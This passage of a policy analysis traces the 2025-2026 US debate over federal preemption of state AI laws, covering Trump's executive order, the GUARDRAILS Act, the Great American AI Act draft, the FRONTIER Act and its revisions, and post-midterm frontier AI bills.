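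States had little to sue over in the order's first months. A state normally has to show that a federal action has injured it or soon will, and as of late April the Commerce Department had neither named a state law nor changed the broadband rules. Democratic attorneys general have readily sued the Trump administration over other issues. Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser had filed or joined 80 lawsuits against it by September 8, 2026, according to his office's *Defending Colorado*.

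States have also used laws that are not specific to AI. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests (Zweifel-Keegan, *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*). The suits rest on general bans on unfair and deceptive practices, which even the sponsors of the 2025 moratorium had said they meant to leave alone.

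The attorneys general are open to federal regulation. On September 24, 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

Democratic-led states kept legislating after the order, although two of them softened major laws. New York Gov. Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act later in December 2025 and softened it in March. Illinois enacted the strictest of the three frontier AI laws in July, and California passed another AI law, SB 813. Connecticut's CART Act began to take effect on October 1 and requires employers to say in legally required layoff notices whether AI played a part, according to Mills.

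Colorado made the biggest retreat when its May rewrite removed the part of the law that Trump had attacked. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) viewed the change more favorably, as a shift in attention from the technology to its effects on people. Federal pressure may have contributed, but Colorado legislators had postponed the original act before Trump signed his order. The rewrite did not satisfy the administration, and less than seven weeks later the FTC made the new law its main example of a state law that federal law might preempt.

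### The White House framework and the GUARDRAILS Act

Trump's order also called for a legislative recommendation to preempt conflicting state laws. The recommendation could not propose overriding lawful state rules on child safety, on data centers and other AI computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. The White House could add other exceptions.

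These exceptions apply only to the recommendation to Congress and do not limit the task force, the Commerce list or the funding conditions. The law firm ZwillGen overstated their scope in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) when it described child safety laws as exempt from "federal preemption efforts".

On March 20, 2026, the White House released the recommendation, which Axios described as a four-page list of priorities rather than a concrete plan. The White House asked Congress to preempt state laws on AI developers' liability and not to create a new federal rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). The recommendation would also bar government intervention in AI content and would not require developers to license the material they use for training. The tech industry praised it. Lawmakers in states with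 leading AI laws criticized the call to stop them from enforcing safety and discrimination rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). Democrats in Congress had little reason to accept the recommendation, since it would take away state protections without creating a federal regulator.

On the same day, Rep. Don Beyer (D-Va.) and 33 other House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill to repeal the December order. The other lead sponsors were Doris Matsui, Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs of California and April McClain Delaney of Maryland. The *GUARDRAILS Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has one operative sentence, which gives Trump's order "no force or effect" and bars spending federal money to carry it out.

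Rep. April McClain Delaney (2026) said the order was "designed to establish a moratorium" on state AI policies. The order does not stop any state from passing or enforcing a law, though a moratorium may be its purpose. Sen. Brian Schatz (D-Hawaii) introduced a Senate version on March 26. Sen. Chris Murphy (D-Conn.) joined him and accused Trump of caring only about the profits of "billionaire buddies in the AI industry".

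The House bill went to the Energy and Commerce and Judiciary committees, and the Senate bill, S. 4216, went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. The Senate bill had five cosponsors and was still in committee in June, according to Legisletter's *S. 4216*. Both bills will expire if they have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. A Democratic House could pass a reintroduced bill, but Trump could veto it.

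Repealing the order would remove the broadband penalty and Trump's instructions to the FCC and FTC. It would not stop the Justice Department from challenging state laws under its ordinary powers, or a later Congress from preempting them. The bill also does not specify what federal rules Democrats would want in the order's place.

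## Which Democrats want a single national standard, and on what terms?

Several prominent Democrats want Congress to set national AI rules, and some have been willing to give up state laws to get them. Gov. Jared Polis of Colorado would have suspended state laws before Congress had written any national rules. In June 2026 Rep. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts offered to override some state laws in exchange for federal duties on frontier developers. By November she wanted federal rules that left stricter state laws in force.

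### Polis and the pause

Polis was already calling for a national standard when he signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024. In his signing statement, he told legislators he had reservations about the law. He argued that differing state rules could hold back innovation and competition, and that the federal government was better placed to protect consumers from discrimination by AI. A year later his office backed the moratorium, arguing that a pause of several years would give Congress time to write protections for all 50 states.

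Colorado's act never took effect, which lends some support to Polis's position. But Congress has debated a general privacy law for years without passing one, and the pause could have expired with no federal AI rules either. Few other Democrats adopted Polis's position, and term limits end his governorship in January 2027.

### The June draft

Trahan's offer put the federal rules and preemption in the same bill. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preempting state AI laws. Trahan wrote that she agreed because of Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities became public in April 2026.

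They released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, joined by two more Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, and two Republicans. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Twice a year, a licensed outside organization would check their compliance and judge whether they were controlling catastrophic risks. Violations could cost $1 million a day.

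The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would license the outside organizations. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. State attorneys general could receive the companies' confidential reports and enforce the federal rules alongside the Justice Department.

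In return, for three years, states could not keep or pass any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development meant what a company does before releasing a model, such as choosing training objectives, training the model and testing it. States could still regulate how people use AI after release. They would also keep general laws on subjects such as civil rights, workplace protections and consumer privacy, and people could still sue over defective products.

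Under the draft, California's AB 2013, which makes developers post summaries of their training data, would have lost its force. Trahan's office objected that the law applies to startups and open-source developers as well as to the largest companies. The draft required transparency only from frontier developers, so Californians would have lost the summaries for most other models.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" California's frontier safety law, SB 53, along with those of New York and Illinois. Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it. Little would have changed for a large developer, since the draft copied much of SB 53, including its 15-day deadline. California legislators would have lost more, because they could not have tightened the law for three years.

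Employees of AI companies might also have lost some protection under the draft. SB 53 protects workers who report dangers, while the draft protected only those who reported violations of federal law. Bullock called this a serious defect because a company could create a grave risk without breaking any law.

### How much would the draft have overridden?

Trahan's office named only five state laws that the draft would preempt or federalize. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, expected courts to find many more. He reasoned that judges would look at a state law's effect rather than its stated subject. In a 2012 case, the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California ban on certain pork sales because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses in a way that states may not. A state law on chatbots might be preempted for the same reason if a company could comply only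 by retraining its model.

By this reading, the draft would almost certainly have overridden Colorado's replacement law, California's privacy rules on automated decisions and a Texas law that, among other things, bans developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so there is no direct precedent for interpreting it. The Future of Privacy Forum also found the line between development and deployment hard to draw, because many state laws cover both.

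Bullock worried even more about the future state laws that the draft would have blocked. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, and the draft would have stopped them from regulating AI development through about 2029, while the technology kept changing. He concluded that the draft contained the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but that its preemption would make it harmful on balance.

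He argues for fixing the draft rather than discarding it because of what a federal agency can do. Illinois requires outside audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. The Commerce Department could set licensing conditions and conflict-of-interest rules for auditors. It could also set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a brief, general framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand more.

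### Why other Democrats rejected it

The House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy opposed the draft the day it was released. Its leaders, Ted Lieu of California, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. The ACLU, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, all opposed the preemption clause, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

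ARI began running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state before the draft appeared. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, said the bill would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. The three-year limit partly addresses this objection, because states would have regained their powers unless Congress renewed the preemption. But CAISI's authority would also have ended then, so Congress would have had to act again to keep the federal regime running.

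Lieu did not oppose federal rules. He agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent, but said members had to build a consensus first. He also said the commission spoke only for itself, not for the party's leaders. The commission planned to give Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, its own framework by the end of 2026.

Bullock replied to the commission that, with a few exceptions, Congress had no stronger bill on offer, and that waiting had drawbacks. On June 12, eight days after the draft came out, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Bullock argued that without a statute, officials would keep improvising like this, with no due process for the companies affected. This is a good argument for passing a federal law soon, but it does not show that the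 law has to preempt state laws.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), Peters said he had backed the June draft to develop a better bill, and that the new one offered uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Subramanyam called it imperfect but wanted something that could "actually pass this Congress". Trahan said it would protect the public while giving developers "a single, clear national standard to build on".

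The new clause dropped the broad category of model development. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, it would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers only in catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The bill expressly preserved laws protecting minors, general laws and state rules on how people and businesses use AI.

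AB 2013 would probably have survived this version, because it concerns training data rather than catastrophic risk and the summary no longer listed it as a target. SB 53's main duties would have been preempted. The summary said the clause was aimed at SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, so the word "new" would not have protected these existing laws. California could probably have kept SB 53's protections for employees, which fall outside the three areas.

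The federal duties also covered a different set of companies. Instead of using SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, the FRONTIER Act applied them to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A frontier developer with $600 million in revenue and $900 million in such spending would have been exempt from the federal framework requirement, and California could no longer have imposed its own. A company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in such spending would have faced duties that SB 53 does not impose on it.

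In some respects the bill was much stronger than any state law. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development or use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

These changes won over some critics of the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in an endorsement published by Capitol Releases. ARI welcomed some changes but still objected to the preemption. Carson noted in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the override would take effect immediately, while the market of licensed auditors would take years to build. He also warned that loose drafting might extend the override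 to state laws protecting patients and consumers.

In July the sponsors replaced their June request for three years of broad preemption with narrow preemption that had no end date. The July version was arguably worse for SB 53, since California could not count on getting its powers back.

Peters's argument about a patchwork of state laws only weakly supports this bill. The three state frontier AI laws it would override are already much alike, and it would leave in place the state hiring rules that differ more. The better justification for the bill is that a federal agency could write and enforce detailed safety rules, but the agency could do that without displacing state laws.

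### The November revision

On November 19, sixteen days after the midterm elections, Trahan published a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act that called for a federal floor. California's AB 2013 and SB 53 would stay in force, but developers in the state would also have to meet any federal requirement that went beyond SB 53.

| | June draft | July FRONTIER Act | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
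| **State laws overridden** | Laws specifically regulating model development | Developer duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | No stricter state laws |
| **Length of preemption** | Three years | No end date | Does not apply to stricter laws |
| **AB 2013** | Overridden | Probably survives | Survives |
| **SB 53** | Replaced by similar federal rules | Main duties overridden; employee protections probably survive | Survives, and California may tighten it |

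The revision gives up the single standard that Peters and Trahan had promised in July. A company would start from one set of federal rules but still have to check each state for stricter ones. The revision also removes what Obernolte had sought from Democrats. Trahan may have had less need to make that concession after the elections, because Democrats will decide which bills reach the House floor from January. H.R. 9925 expires when this Congress ends, so the new terms matter mainly for the next one. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

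### Klobuchar's talks with Republican leaders

Sen. Amy Klobuchar (D-Minn.) has been negotiating a separate bill with Sen. Ted Cruz and Senate Majority Leader John Thune (R-S.D.). Their draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays Reuters reporting. The negotiators had not published any text by September 14, so it was unclear which state laws they meant to override.

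In exchange, the federal government would gain new power over AI companies. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how far that power would go or who would run the safety tests.

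Klobuchar said that any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. That condition concerns federal oversight and does not show how much state law she would trade for it. Her vote against the 2025 moratorium does not show this either, since that proposal included no federal rules in return.

On September 10, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators negotiating a bipartisan bill might introduce it as early as the following week. The talks do not seem to have produced a bill by December 4, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, none from these negotiators.

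### After the midterms

Democrats retake Congress in January 2027, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). In November, Senate Democrats were debating how to set AI rules quickly, and one senator had proposed a select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

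The three bills that Hashim and colleagues counted would all leave stricter state laws in place, which they called "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". They include Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, from Reps. Don Beyer (D-Va.), Sara Jacobs (D-Calif.) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah). Beyer and Jacobs had earlier led the GUARDRAILS Act, which would cancel Trump's order against state AI laws. The SAFE AI Act sets out federal rules they would accept.

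Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline on November 19, the same day as Trahan's revision, and a draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The proposal would require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, and would let the government use emergency powers to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Her support shows that a federal floor can attract at least one Republican, and she represents a state whose AI laws the White House has tried to hold back.

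The third bill, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, goes furthest, requiring developers to get a federal license before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues wrote that this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

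The main obstacle to these bills is that Democrats alone cannot overcome the Senate's 60-vote threshold and Trump's veto. Republican leaders also want preemption, and a federal floor would leave stricter state laws in place. Democrats may therefore have to choose between waiting for a more favorable Congress or president and reopening the kind of trade Trahan offered in June.

Lieu's commission has until December 31 to deliver the framework it promised Jeffries. There was no public sign of it by December 5.
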